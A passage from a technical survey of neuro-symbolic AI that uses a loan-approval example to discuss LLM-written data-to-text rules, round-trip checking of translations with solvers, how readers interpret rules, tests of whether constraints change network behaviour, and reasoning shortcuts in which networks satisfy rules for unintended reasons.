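Similar wording also doesn't guarantee the same meaning. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that ends "and is raining today". Changing the ending to "and is not raining today" makes the sentence contradict the original, but the BLEU score is still 0.74.

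### Letting a language model write the translation rules

A language model can also write the templates, which ordinary code then applies. The model's mistakes stay in a file that people can read and correct, and the same rule always produces the same text.

Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, tried this on short lists of facts. For each training example, Llama 3 70B wrote Python code to turn the facts into a sentence. If the code failed or its output differed too much from the reference sentence, the model had to correct the code. This took about seven hours and produced 3,408 rules, typically five lines long. The model later added about 110,000 more for other combinations of facts.

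The table compares these rules with Llama 3 writing the text directly and with BART, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. People measured the error rates by checking 75 examples.

| | Llama 3 directly | Fine-tuned BART | Rules written by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Texts with a major invention | 7% | 33% | 13% |
| Texts with an omission | 7% | 19% | 8% |
| Time for the whole test set | 106 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |

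The rules invented facts much less often than BART. They seem slightly worse than Llama 3 itself, but the difference is only about five texts. Their main advantage is that people can repair them. A programmer fixed five faulty examples in an average of three minutes each, without reducing the overall scores.

The automatic test for new rules is too weak for legal or financial text. It accepts any output within five single-character edits of the reference. Changing "and" to "or" takes three edits, and inserting "not" with a space takes four, so a rule with either mistake could pass.

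*Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems* (Simonazzi and Dal Palù, 2026) describes a system in which three language-model agents draft rules and a person approves each one. The first agent writes example sentences, the second describes the pattern behind them, and the third turns that description into code in Prolog, a logic programming language. The symbolic system then applies the approved code and records every step, so anyone can trace a finished sentence back to the rules that produced it.

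One of their rules rewrites "A is greater than B" as "B is less than A". The published code swaps A and B for every comparison but replaces only "greater" and "less" with their opposites. Unless another part of the program prevents it, "A is older than B" would become "B is older than A". Although the example shows that a reviewer can miss such a mistake, a reviewer can also find it by reading a few lines of code, which would be impossible if the same behavior were in a language model's weights.

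Each step of rule writing cost about a cent or less. Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that the new rules made the text more varied, but they give no measurements of its quality.

### Translating the text back into logic

Whichever method produced the text, the lender can check it by turning it back into a formula:

1. Give the text to a person or a language model that has not seen the original rule, along with a list of the inputs and their meanings.
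2. Ask for a formula.
3. Have a solver such as Z3 search for an applicant who gets different decisions from the two formulas.
4. If there is one, correct the text and repeat the check. Counting the affected applicants shows how serious the mistake was.

Suppose line 3 is the formula "s ≥ 7 and d ≤ 6", and a translator turns it into "Applicants with an income of at least 7 or a debt of at most 6 get a loan". The solver could return an applicant with income 2 and debt 1, who gets a loan under the text but not under the list. With the rejection for debt above 7 still in force, the list approves 2,800 of the 10,000 hypothetical applicants and the text approves 6,300, so writing "or" instead of "and" changes 35% of the decisions.

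The comparison needs a solver because language models may not detect such differences. When Karia and colleagues asked models whether two formulas were equivalent, the answers were reliable only for very short formulas.

They also tested the translation itself by having seventeen models turn randomly generated formulas into text and back, then comparing the results with a theorem prover. For most types of formula, no model preserved the meaning more than half the time when the formula had more than 20 logical operators. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, also failed to preserve it reliably. The loan list needs only four operators, but the 114 clauses that NEUROLOGIC extracted from a tweet classifier need hundreds.

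Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on Texas traffic and wildlife laws. Its models translated each law into logic, back into text and into logic again. If the two formulas differed, a model identified the step that had gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. The table shows how often the formulas matched.

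| Laws | Translating model | No repair | Model finds its own errors | Claude finds GPT's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (150) | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic (150) | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife (77) | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife (76) | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT diagnosed its own errors poorly. It attributed them to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic laws and 97% for the wildlife laws. A different prompt greatly reduced this tendency.

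Amrollahi and colleagues found four common causes of failure among the laws that no method could repair. The fixed vocabulary sometimes lacked a necessary term, the two formulas sometimes combined "and" and "or" differently, and exceptions could turn into their opposites. Numerical limits that depended on another quantity also often lost that dependence. The exact loan rule has such a limit, since the required income rises with debt. If the text reduced the rule to "income at least 5 and debt at most 7", 400 of the 10,000 applicants would be wrongly approved.

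A match doesn't prove that the text is right, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a model translates "d ≤ 6" as "debt below 6" and then translates "debt below 6" back to "d ≤ 6". The formulas match, but an applicant with a debt of exactly 6 will think that they don't qualify. If each translation fails independently 10% of the time, and one-tenth of double failures restore the original formula, the chance that two mistakes cancel out is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if the same model does both translations, its mistakes are probably correlated, so a different model or a person should do the second one.

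Amrollahi and colleagues checked for this with a small language model that compared each law with its retranslated text. After repair, the model flagged 9% to 24% of the laws that had passed the solver's test and 14% to 45% of those that had failed. Passing the test therefore suggests that a translation is accurate but doesn't guarantee it. The comparison is rough, because the small model makes mistakes on legal text and each group of failed laws contained only 11 to 26.

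The check can also miss an omission that the lender would care about. Line 1 of the loan list, the debt limit, changes no decisions, so a text that left it out would pass, and its reader would not learn that the limit exists. Checking each line separately as well would catch the omission.

### What readers can predict

A correct text is useful only if people can apply it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this with invented rules about which foods or medicines suit different aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts participants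 had to learn.

Across tasks and subjects, new concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. The lender should therefore hesitate to define a term like "heavily indebted" just to avoid repeating "debt above 6".

More rules generally make the reader's task harder. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that lists of more than about ten rules can become daunting, though this is a rule of thumb, not a measured threshold. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study of house prices in which people found it harder to make accurate predictions with longer explanations. They also cite a credit-scoring study in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats, so a bank might do better with a small table than with paragraphs.

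Longer rules can still seem more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), participants chose which of two rules seemed more plausible. They tended to prefer the longer rule on two of the datasets, including one about mushrooms. A bank that asks customers which explanation they like could therefore choose one that they find harder to apply.

There is less evidence about negation. In a small survey for *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), participants disagreed about explanations that contained "not". One participant seldom made decisions based on the absence of a word, and so considered most of these explanations noise. The survey asked about preference, and there seems to be no study that isolates how negation affects predictions from rules. For numbers, a writer can avoid negation by replacing "debt is not at most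 7" with "debt is above 7". A rule such as "there is a bathtub and no bed" has no equally simple alternative.

Plain wording may not help much if the reasoning is difficult. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. The rules appeared as formulas, as English text from templates, or as decision trees. Average accuracy was 45%, and neither the format nor the complexity of the rules made a statistically significant difference. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "yes", and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

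Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider every plan that the rules allowed, which is much harder than applying a list of loan rules to one applicant, as a loan officer does. A compliance officer who reads the list to decide whether it can ever approve someone with debt above 7 faces the same kind of problem as the participants, and should use a solver instead.

### Clear text that is false of the network

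The letter to the applicant with income 6 and debt 5.2 is easy to understand and follows from the list. If the bank uses the list to make decisions, the letter is also true. But if the network makes the decisions, with the debt limit applied to its output, the applicant is entitled to a loan, because the score is 6 − 10.4 + 7 = 2.6. The list is then only a surrogate for the network, and clearer wording would not correct the list's mistake. Rules over hidden units can also mislead because a unit's name may fit only part of the time.

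The lender can measure both kinds of error together by turning the text back into a formula and comparing the formula's decisions with those of the system it actually runs. The text with the mistaken "or" agrees with that system on 68% of applicants, while the list agrees on 97%. Most of the error therefore comes from the translation, and a better surrogate would not fix it. After correcting the wording, the lender can state the remaining error in the text: "This summary matches 97% of our decisions. In the other 3%, we approved a loan that the summary would refuse."

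## Testing whether constraints change what the model does

The line of code that sets the debt limit changes 25 of the loan network's 10,000 decisions from approvals to refusals, and algebra shows which 25 without an experiment. Finding a constraint's effect on a larger model requires a test, and the result depends heavily on what the tester compares and counts.

### What to compare and what to count

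The natural test compares the constrained network with the same network without the constraint. Both versions need the same architecture, data and amount of tuning, because extra tuning alone could make the constrained version look better. If a correction step follows the network, the tester should count violations before and after that step. The table lists these counts for five versions of the loan network on the 10,000 hypothetical applicants.

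| Version | Violations before correction | Violations in final decisions | Permitted loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Original plus the line of code | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, steeper debt penalty | 0 | 0 | 183 |
| Retrained, lower constant | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Declines everyone | 0 | 0 | 3,100 |

Four versions end with no violations, but they aren't equally good. The line of code doesn't change the network, so removing it would bring back all 25 violations. Retraining does change the network, but the retrained versions decline some loans that the lender was willing to make. The network that declines everyone has no violations but is useless, so a compliance figure means little without an accuracy figure.

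The test should also include inputs unlike those in training. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a rich district where incomes range only from 8 to 10. The original network's violation ratio there is 1.25%, five times as high as before, although the network is unchanged. The line of code still blocks approvals that break the rule, because it works the same way for every applicant. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will avoid them, because it acts only during training, on the inputs the engineer supplied.

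Finally, in an edit test, the tester changes the rule and measures the behaviour again. Suppose the lender lowers its debt limit from 7 to 6. With the line of code, the 200 approvals for debts between 6 and 7 become refusals at once. The network with the steeper penalty still approves 67 of these applicants until someone retrains it. Editing a surrogate changes no decisions. If the edit involves retraining, the tester also needs a copy trained for just as long without the new rule, because extra training alone could change the behaviour.

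### How a sample can miss the violations

Suppose a tester draws 200 applicants at random and runs them through the original network. Each has a 0.25% chance of being a forbidden approval, so the chance of finding none is

0.9975²⁰⁰ = 0.61

The tester would therefore have a 61% chance of seeing no violations in 200 cases. That result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation ratio is below about 1.5%, which is six times the true ratio. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, the tester would need 1,197 cases.

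Sampling where the rule applies is more efficient. Among 200 applicants with debts above 7, the chance of missing every violation falls to 19%. The formulas for the network's regions narrow the search further, to incomes above 9 and debts between 7 and 8. The network approves a quarter of the applicants in that range in violation of the rule, so 11 cases are enough for a 95% chance of finding a violation. The tester still needs a random sample to estimate how common violations are among real applicants.

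### Random rules with known answers

Buleshnyi and colleagues built NeSySy, a program that generates test tasks in bulk. It creates a constraint and a dataset whose correct answers all satisfy that constraint, so a tester can measure accuracy and constraint violations on the same cases. In the main comparison, networks predicted 15 yes-or-no outputs from 10 numbers.

Each constraint is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three outputs, or their opposites, with "or". More clauses per output make the constraint stricter. With 15 outputs and two clauses per output, there are 30 clauses. Each rules out an eighth of all combinations of output values, so roughly 600 of the 32,768 should remain.

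An ordinary network performed worst at about this ratio. A constraint with fewer clauses rules out little, while one with more leaves so few answers that guessing among them becomes easy. In 3,000 generated examples, about 75 different answers appeared at a ratio of 2 and about 15 at a ratio of 4.

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared the ordinary network with one that added the CCN+ correction layer, one that used a solver to repair forbidden outputs, and their own sequential model, which predicts the outputs one after another and was never given the constraint. Their results are normally averages over 25 runs (five datasets with five training runs each), and this comparison uses the best of several network sizes for each method. Gains are percentage-point increases in the share of outputs that are entirely correct.

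| Clauses per output | Violations, ordinary network | Gain, CCN+ | Gain, solver repair | Gain, sequential model | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.46% | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 | 1.12% |
| 3 | 8.68% | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 | 0.44% |
| 4 | 4.04% | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 | 0.00% |

CCN+ and solver repair both bring violations to zero, so they differ only in accuracy. CCN+ gained 1.02 points with a standard error of 0.77, so its gain could easily be due to chance. Repair gained 3.86 points, which is clearly a real improvement. Repair changes only the outputs that break the constraint, about 10.46% of all outputs, so it found the right answer for a little over a third of those it changed. The rest satisfied the constraint after repair but were still wrong.

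The most accurate model had no information about the constraint. The ordinary network predicts each output separately, so it can't easily learn that certain answers go together, and a constraint helps partly by compensating for that weakness. With only the ordinary network as a baseline, researchers would attribute to the constraint gains that a better architecture also provides. Buleshnyi and colleagues therefore recommend including a sequential model. This model doesn't guarantee that its outputs satisfy the constraint, so they also suggest adding solver repair, which they have not yet tried.

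More training data reduced the gains. The next table shows the change in accuracy at two clauses per output, again compared with the ordinary network.

| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.82 | +5.29 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +0.02 | +6.14 | +9.40 |
| 4,000 | −0.59 | +2.91 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | −0.89 | +2.40 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | −1.31 | +1.70 | +3.91 |

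Semantic loss showed the same pattern on handwritten digits. With 16,000 examples, the network was less accurate with the CCN+ layer than without any constraint. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect that the layer's corrections encourage shortcuts in training. Constraints seem most useful for improving accuracy when labels are scarce, but a lender that needs a guarantee still needs it when data is plentiful.

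For numerical outputs with two clauses each, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer raised the average error by about 38% compared with using no constraint, while solver repair lowered it by about 3%. At three and four clauses, the layer timed out, and repair lowered the error by 4% and 5%. The researchers tried only one order of the outputs, and the layer might have done better with another.

On these numerical tasks, as the constraints became stricter, the ordinary network's predictions got closer to the correct values but further from the nearest permitted ones. A tester who measured only the error would have concluded that stricter rules improved the network's behaviour.

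#### Separate rules for separate regions

In another experiment, Buleshnyi and colleagues divided the inputs into one to five regions, based on the value of a single input, and gave each region its own constraint. As the number of regions grew, the ordinary network broke the rules more often and became less accurate, for both yes-or-no and numerical outputs. The network has to learn each rule and where it applies, since an answer allowed on one side of a boundary may be forbidden on the other. The lender's rule has one boundary, at a debt of 7. A bank with separate limits for students, pensioners and businesses should expect more violations if it relies on training alone, so it has more reason to enforce the limits on the output.

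#### What the generated tasks leave out

NeSySy's tasks are synthetic, with random rules and small networks. Buleshnyi and colleagues have not yet used them to test any method that trains with a rule penalty. The program also can't express constraints that link several inputs, such as a requirement to treat two similar applicants alike.

The way it creates the correct answers may also favour solver repair. For this comparison, a network proposed an answer for each input, and a solver replaced every forbidden answer with the nearest permitted one. Solver repair makes the same correction to the tested model's predictions. In a separate experiment, the researchers discarded forbidden proposals instead of repairing them, and the ordinary network's accuracy was 91% rather than 71%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from using a solver to make the data, which isn't how past loan decisions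 were produced.

### Rules that people wrote for real data

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) introduced the street-scene dataset in which a traffic light cannot walk. It added 243 constraints to 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. A model labels each road user or traffic light in a frame by type, action and location, choosing from 41 labels. Most of the constraints (214) forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green for the same light. Others require, for example, that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

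The researchers kept only constraints that all the human labels satisfied. This excluded "pedestrians cross at crossings", which pedestrians ignore. It also excluded the sensible rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car, because some labels violated it by mistake.

Six video models trained without the constraints broke at least one constraint in more than 90% of their predictions at every confidence threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, though *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives the minimum as 89%. The more accurate models did not always break fewer constraints.

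Some of the violations behind a figure above 90% must be missing labels rather than impossible combinations of labels. One constraint requires every box to contain some kind of road user or traffic light, and another requires every road user to have a location. At a threshold of 1, a model assigns no labels, and every prediction breaks exactly these two constraints. The violation ratio was highest, at 99%, for the threshold of 0.9, so many of the violations there were probably missing labels. A car's software might handle a box with no label safely, but a light labelled both red and green is a real problem. Both count equally in the violation ratio, so a tester should also report which rules the model breaks.

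Giunchiglia and colleagues then added penalties during training, corrections to the output, or both. The best model used both. Its violation ratio was zero, compared with at least 92% for the same model without constraints, and its detection score rose from 30.78 to 31.81 out of 100. That small gain may be luck, because the researchers tried nine constrained versions of each model, and the best of nine would probably beat the original slightly by chance. The result also doesn't show how much the penalty changed the network before the correction.

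Penalties on this scale take a lot of memory and training time. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the standard way to compute a fuzzy penalty needs five large three-dimensional tables for every video frame, which makes training impossible with normal batches of video. A typical ROAD-R constraint involves only about three of the 41 labels, so most of each table would be empty, and the paper's version saves memory by storing only the entries that matter. In *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which applies similar penalties to a larger set of American driving videos, training with the constraints still took about 2.75 times as long as training without them.

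*ROAD-Waymo* also shows that detectors can lose accuracy in a different city. A detector trained on Oxford footage scored 24.1 for recognising road users there but only 5.3 on the American footage. One trained on the American footage lost less, scoring 15.4 on that footage and 11.8 in Oxford. These scores measure accuracy, not violations. A traffic light can't be both red and green in either country, so a correction step would leave zero violations in both places, even where most of the detections were wrong.

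#### Where ordinary networks already comply

Ordinary networks may rarely break rules that look important. In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks on 11 datasets with between 1 and 344 constraints each. The networks broke a constraint in 10% to 20% of predictions on four datasets, and in at most 0.1% on the other seven. The table gives five examples. Accuracy is the share of cases in which every label is right, and CCN is an earlier, simpler version of CCN+.

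| Dataset | Violations, ordinary network | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, CCN | Accuracy, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 16.7% | 61.8% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Emotions | 10.7% | 26.4% | 31.1% | 34.9% |
| Yeast | 10.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Arts | 0.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% | 36.5% |
| CAL500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On CAL500, a dataset of songs with 174 labels each, the ordinary network never broke a constraint, but it also never predicted all of a song's labels correctly. The ordinary network broke no constraints on Arts either, yet the sequential model raised accuracy by almost 16 points, so that gain can't have come from better compliance. Adding a solver to guarantee that the sequential model satisfied the constraints barely changed its accuracy on any dataset.

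The same experiments include a rule penalty, which the NeSySy comparison lacks. The researchers hid some of the training labels and trained the model to lower the probability of any forbidden answer among its five most likely answers. The results were erratic. On a dataset of medical texts, the penalty raised accuracy by 5.4 points with half of the labels hidden but lowered it by 3.3 points with 30% hidden. On Genbase, a set of protein records, accuracy fell by 70.5 points with 90% of the labels hidden. Such a penalty seems to need a reasonable number of labels.

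### Rules about actions

A program that acts can break a rule at every step. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests a method called NSAM on puzzles in which some moves are illegal. In sudoku, for instance, a program may not put a 3 in a row that already has one. NSAM works as follows:

1. A neural network looks at the board, which may be an image, and estimates what is in each cell.
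2. A circuit built from the puzzle's constraints excludes impossible descriptions, such as a cell with two numbers, and picks the most probable of the rest.
3. The program checks each move against this description and sets the probability of every illegal move to 0.
4. It chooses among the remaining moves and learns from the result.

Nobody tells the network what is in the cells. It learns from feedback about whether each move led to a violation.

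The program learns to choose moves with PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error, so PPO alone is a good stand-in for the learner without the constraint. The comparison also includes PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes violations, and PLPG, which makes moves less likely if they are probably illegal. The table shows the share of training attempts at a puzzle that contained at least one illegal move.

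| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Colouring a graph (the fourth of four) | 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Sudoku from images, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Across all 16 tasks, NSAM broke a rule in 0.1% to 6.1% of its attempts, and its final score matched or beat those of the other methods on every task. These effects are large, but counting by attempt makes them look larger. If a puzzle takes 25 moves, a program that breaks a rule on 10% of its moves will break at least one in 93% of its attempts. By the same arithmetic, NSAM's 4.3% corresponds to about one illegal move in 570.

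NSAM still makes illegal moves because its mask depends on the network's reading of the board. If the network reads a 3 as an 8, the mask may allow a second 3 in the row. Violations were more common early in training, before the network had learned to read the board.

Two further experiments help show that the logic itself matters. When the researchers replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became very unstable. They also trained NSAM and PPO-Lagrangian on a single illegal move. PPO-Lagrangian became less likely to make that one move, while NSAM became less likely to make four moves that the same rule forbids. The researchers have so far given the method complete and correct rules, and they leave wrong or unknown rules to future work.

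### Changing a rule and measuring again

Route, Interpret, Repeat, the method that sends images to several readable experts, includes an experiment that resembles an edit test. Ghosh and colleagues placed pictures of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water and landbirds mostly in forests. A classifier trained on these pictures relied on the background. It correctly classified 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. For one waterbird that the classifier mistook for a landbird, an expert's rule contained the concept "forest".

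The researchers then added layers that remove background information from the classifier's internal features, trained the classifier further, and fitted new experts to it. Accuracy for waterbirds was now between 89% and 91% on both backgrounds, and the new rules no longer included the background.

The rule exposed the fault, but the new layers and extra training fixed it, rather than an edit to the rule. Someone who already suspected the backgrounds could have applied the same remedy without any rules. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the remedy, because the figures before it are for the classifier and those after it are for the experts, which may leave the hardest images to a residual network. The absence of background concepts from the later rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method gives its experts only concepts that it can detect with at least 70% accuracy.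 After the change, accuracy for every background concept fell well below that level, so none of them could have appeared in a rule.

Another experiment by Ghosh and colleagues provides more evidence about control. They replaced the predicted values of 20 concepts with the true ones for the harder bird photographs, and accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. Setting the ten most important concepts to zero instead lowered accuracy by 53%. They did not retrain the model between the two measurements, so the change in concepts must have caused the change in output, as one would expect of executed rules.

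#### Teaching a network that a quagga is not a zebra

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, started from a new rule. They took GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and trained simple detectors to find concepts such as "striped" and "horse-like" in its internal features. They could then use these concepts to query the network with logical statements. The statement "anything horse-like and striped is a zebra" had a degree of truth of 0.98 over 3,000 images.

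That is wrong for the quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown coat, and the network classified a picture of one as a zebra. The researchers wrote a rule to change this: if an animal is horse-like and striped but not black and white, it is not a zebra. They added the rule to the training objective as a fuzzy penalty, using Logic Tensor Networks, and its degree of truth rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of retraining. For the picture of the quagga, "zebra" fell to 0.08, while "horse-like and striped" was still 0.97.

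This is a better edit test than the waterbirds one, because the rule specified the change and the researchers measured the behaviour before and after it. They also checked that the network had not stopped recognising stripes. It could still have satisfied the rule by treating brown animals as black and white, and they give no figure for that concept. They also give no figures for ordinary zebras or the network's other classes, so the edit may have had side effects. A useful control would be to label a few brown striped animals "not a zebra" and train for the same five rounds. If that worked equally well, the logic would be a convenient way to express the correction but not the reason it worked.

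After retraining, the rule's effect is in the weights, so someone who changes their mind about quaggas has to train the network again rather than just delete the sentence, as they could with the lender's line of code.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also describe earlier experiments on income, credit risk and reoffending. The constraints required, for example, that the model predict the same default rate for men and women in the same risk class. Fairness measures improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Because the constraint applied to averages, the model could meet it and still treat a particular man and woman with the same risk differently.

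### Tests on language models

The models discussed so far in this section are small by current standards. Language models break logical rules. For example, they may accept that a mortgage is a loan and that every loan is a debt, yet deny that a mortgage is a debt. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), training on large sets of questions and answers doesn't solve this problem.

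Some evidence suggests that adding a constraint in training helps. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trained models with an objective based on the probability that their answers satisfy given rules. These models were more factual and more consistent than those using ConCoRD, an earlier method that corrects a model's answers afterwards with a solver. The advantage was greatest for facts not seen in training, which suggests that the models learned more than a list of corrected answers. The paper leaves larger models and more complex rules to future work.

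Two years later, *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) still says that most training treats each question separately. It proposes objectives that score pairs of answers together, either with a penalty or as a hard requirement on the model's weights. Another option is to find the answer probabilities closest to the model's own that satisfy the constraint, then train the model towards them. These are proposals rather than results. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also leave language models to future research.

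The sequential model in the NeSySy tests predicts its outputs one at a time, as a language model does, and it learned most of its constraint from examples. A large language model might do the same for a rule that its training text nearly always follows. But the sequential model had 15 yes-or-no outputs, and none of its training examples violated the constraint. Internet text contains many contradictions, and a bank's own debt limit may not appear in it.

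No published study seems to have put a current large model through all the comparisons at the start of this section. For the lender's letters, such a test would be fairly cheap:

1. Have the model write to 1,000 applicants with debts between 6 and 8, once with the debt limit enforced and once without.
2. Count the letters that offer a forbidden loan and those that refuse a permitted one.
3. Repeat this with applications in different wording, or in another language.
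4. Lower the limit from 7 to 6, and check whether the letters to people with debts between 6 and 7 change while the others stay the same.

A person would have to read at least a sample of the letters, because a search for the word "approved" would miss an offer phrased differently.

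## Checking that a rule is obeyed for the intended reason

The lender's debt limit can't be obeyed for the wrong reason, because debt is a number on the application form. Suppose instead that the lender uses scanned bank statements. Two small networks, called detectors, predict the concepts "high debt" and "missed payments" from each scan, and the lender declines anyone with either problem. If the "high debt" detector learned to respond to missed payments, and the "missed payments" detector to high debt, every decision would still be correct. The violation ratio would be zero, but many rejection letters would give a false reason.

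This is a reasoning shortcut. A hard constraint does not prevent it, because the predicted concepts and the decision satisfy the rule whatever those concepts mean. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) accept that shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate decisions that comply with the rule. Shortcuts cause harm when someone reads the explanation or uses the concepts under a different rule.

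### What the labels leave open

A detector f turns an input x into concepts f(x), and a rule β turns those concepts into a label. Let g(x) be the true concepts. If people label only the final decisions, training compares β(f(x)) with β(g(x)) and has no access to g(x) itself. The detector takes a reasoning shortcut if

β(f(x)) = β(g(x)) for every x in the data, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some x

A model that outputs probabilities meets the definition when it gives the labels the highest possible likelihood but its concept probabilities differ from the true ones.

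Marconato and colleagues show that a detector reaches the highest likelihood exactly when its labels match the true ones throughout the data. So if the rule β gives the same label to two different combinations of concepts, other detectors can reach the same likelihood as the intended one. More data may not help, even if the data cover every combination without errors.

The main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. Only a clear road has the label "go", so the detector has to report it correctly. The other three situations (a red light, a pedestrian, or both) all have the label "stop", so the detector can report any of the three for each of them. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit every label, only one of which is intended.

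One of the other 26 swaps the two concepts, pedestrians and red lights. The swap causes no errors until the same detector is used in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The ambulance could then mistake pedestrians for a red light and drive on.

| On the road | Detector reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct action | Emergency rule, swapped concepts |
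|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | go |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

If an ambulance's detector reports a pedestrian only when the crossing is empty, the ambulance will wait at empty crossings and drive at pedestrians. A solver would still prove that it never drives on when the concept "pedestrian" is true, because the proof covers only the detector's output.

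An exclusive-or rule leaves fewer possibilities. Suppose one detector reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ. The detector could map 0 and 1 to readings in four ways. Two of these, reading every digit as 0 or every digit as 1, give the wrong label whenever the digits differ. The other two, the correct reading and its opposite, both fit every label, because swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change whether two digits differ. One digit labelled with its own value would distinguish these two mappings.

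### Rules that hold because their condition never does

The rule "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a network can achieve vacuous compliance by never predicting P. If the bank's "high debt" detector never fired, the rule "if debt is high, decline" would hold for every applicant and stop no loans.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested how often networks obey a rule for an unintended reason. They trained networks to read handwritten digits but removed the labels from all the sixes, so the networks had to learn sixes from a rule: if an image turned upside down is a nine, the image is a six. DeepProbLog, DeepStochLog and NeurASP in the table are existing systems that combine networks with logic programs.

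| Method | Upside-down sixes not read as nines | Sixes recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

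With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule for every six in the test but recognised none of them. Without the rule, it had classified two-thirds of the upside-down sixes as nines. Training with the rule stopped it from making this error but did not help it learn anything about sixes.

Takemura and Inoue's own method represents the rules as a matrix, with a row for each rule and columns for the basic statements and their negations. Each network output stands for one statement. Multiplying the matrix by the outputs shows how far each rule is violated, and training reduces the violations.

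For a rule "if P then Q", this amounts to the Łukasiewicz penalty, which lowers P as strongly as it raises Q, so nothing in the formula prevents the network from satisfying the rule simply by making P false. Takemura and Inoue credit the one-to-one link between outputs and statements, which they say forces the network to give definite answers. But NeurASP also has such a link and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog recognised the most sixes without one. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the link alone is not enough and that how the network is optimised also matters.

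Even their own network failed to classify 77.7% of the upside-down sixes as nines, so the rule still held vacuously for most sixes. When they hid the nines instead, their method recognised 65.6% of the nines, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%. The method clearly helps, but it isn't the best in these tests, all of which used handwritten digits.

### Symmetries in the constraints

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a problem for a solver. A mapping assigns a concept to each network output, and the constraints rule some mappings out. The task has no shortcuts if only the intended mapping is left.

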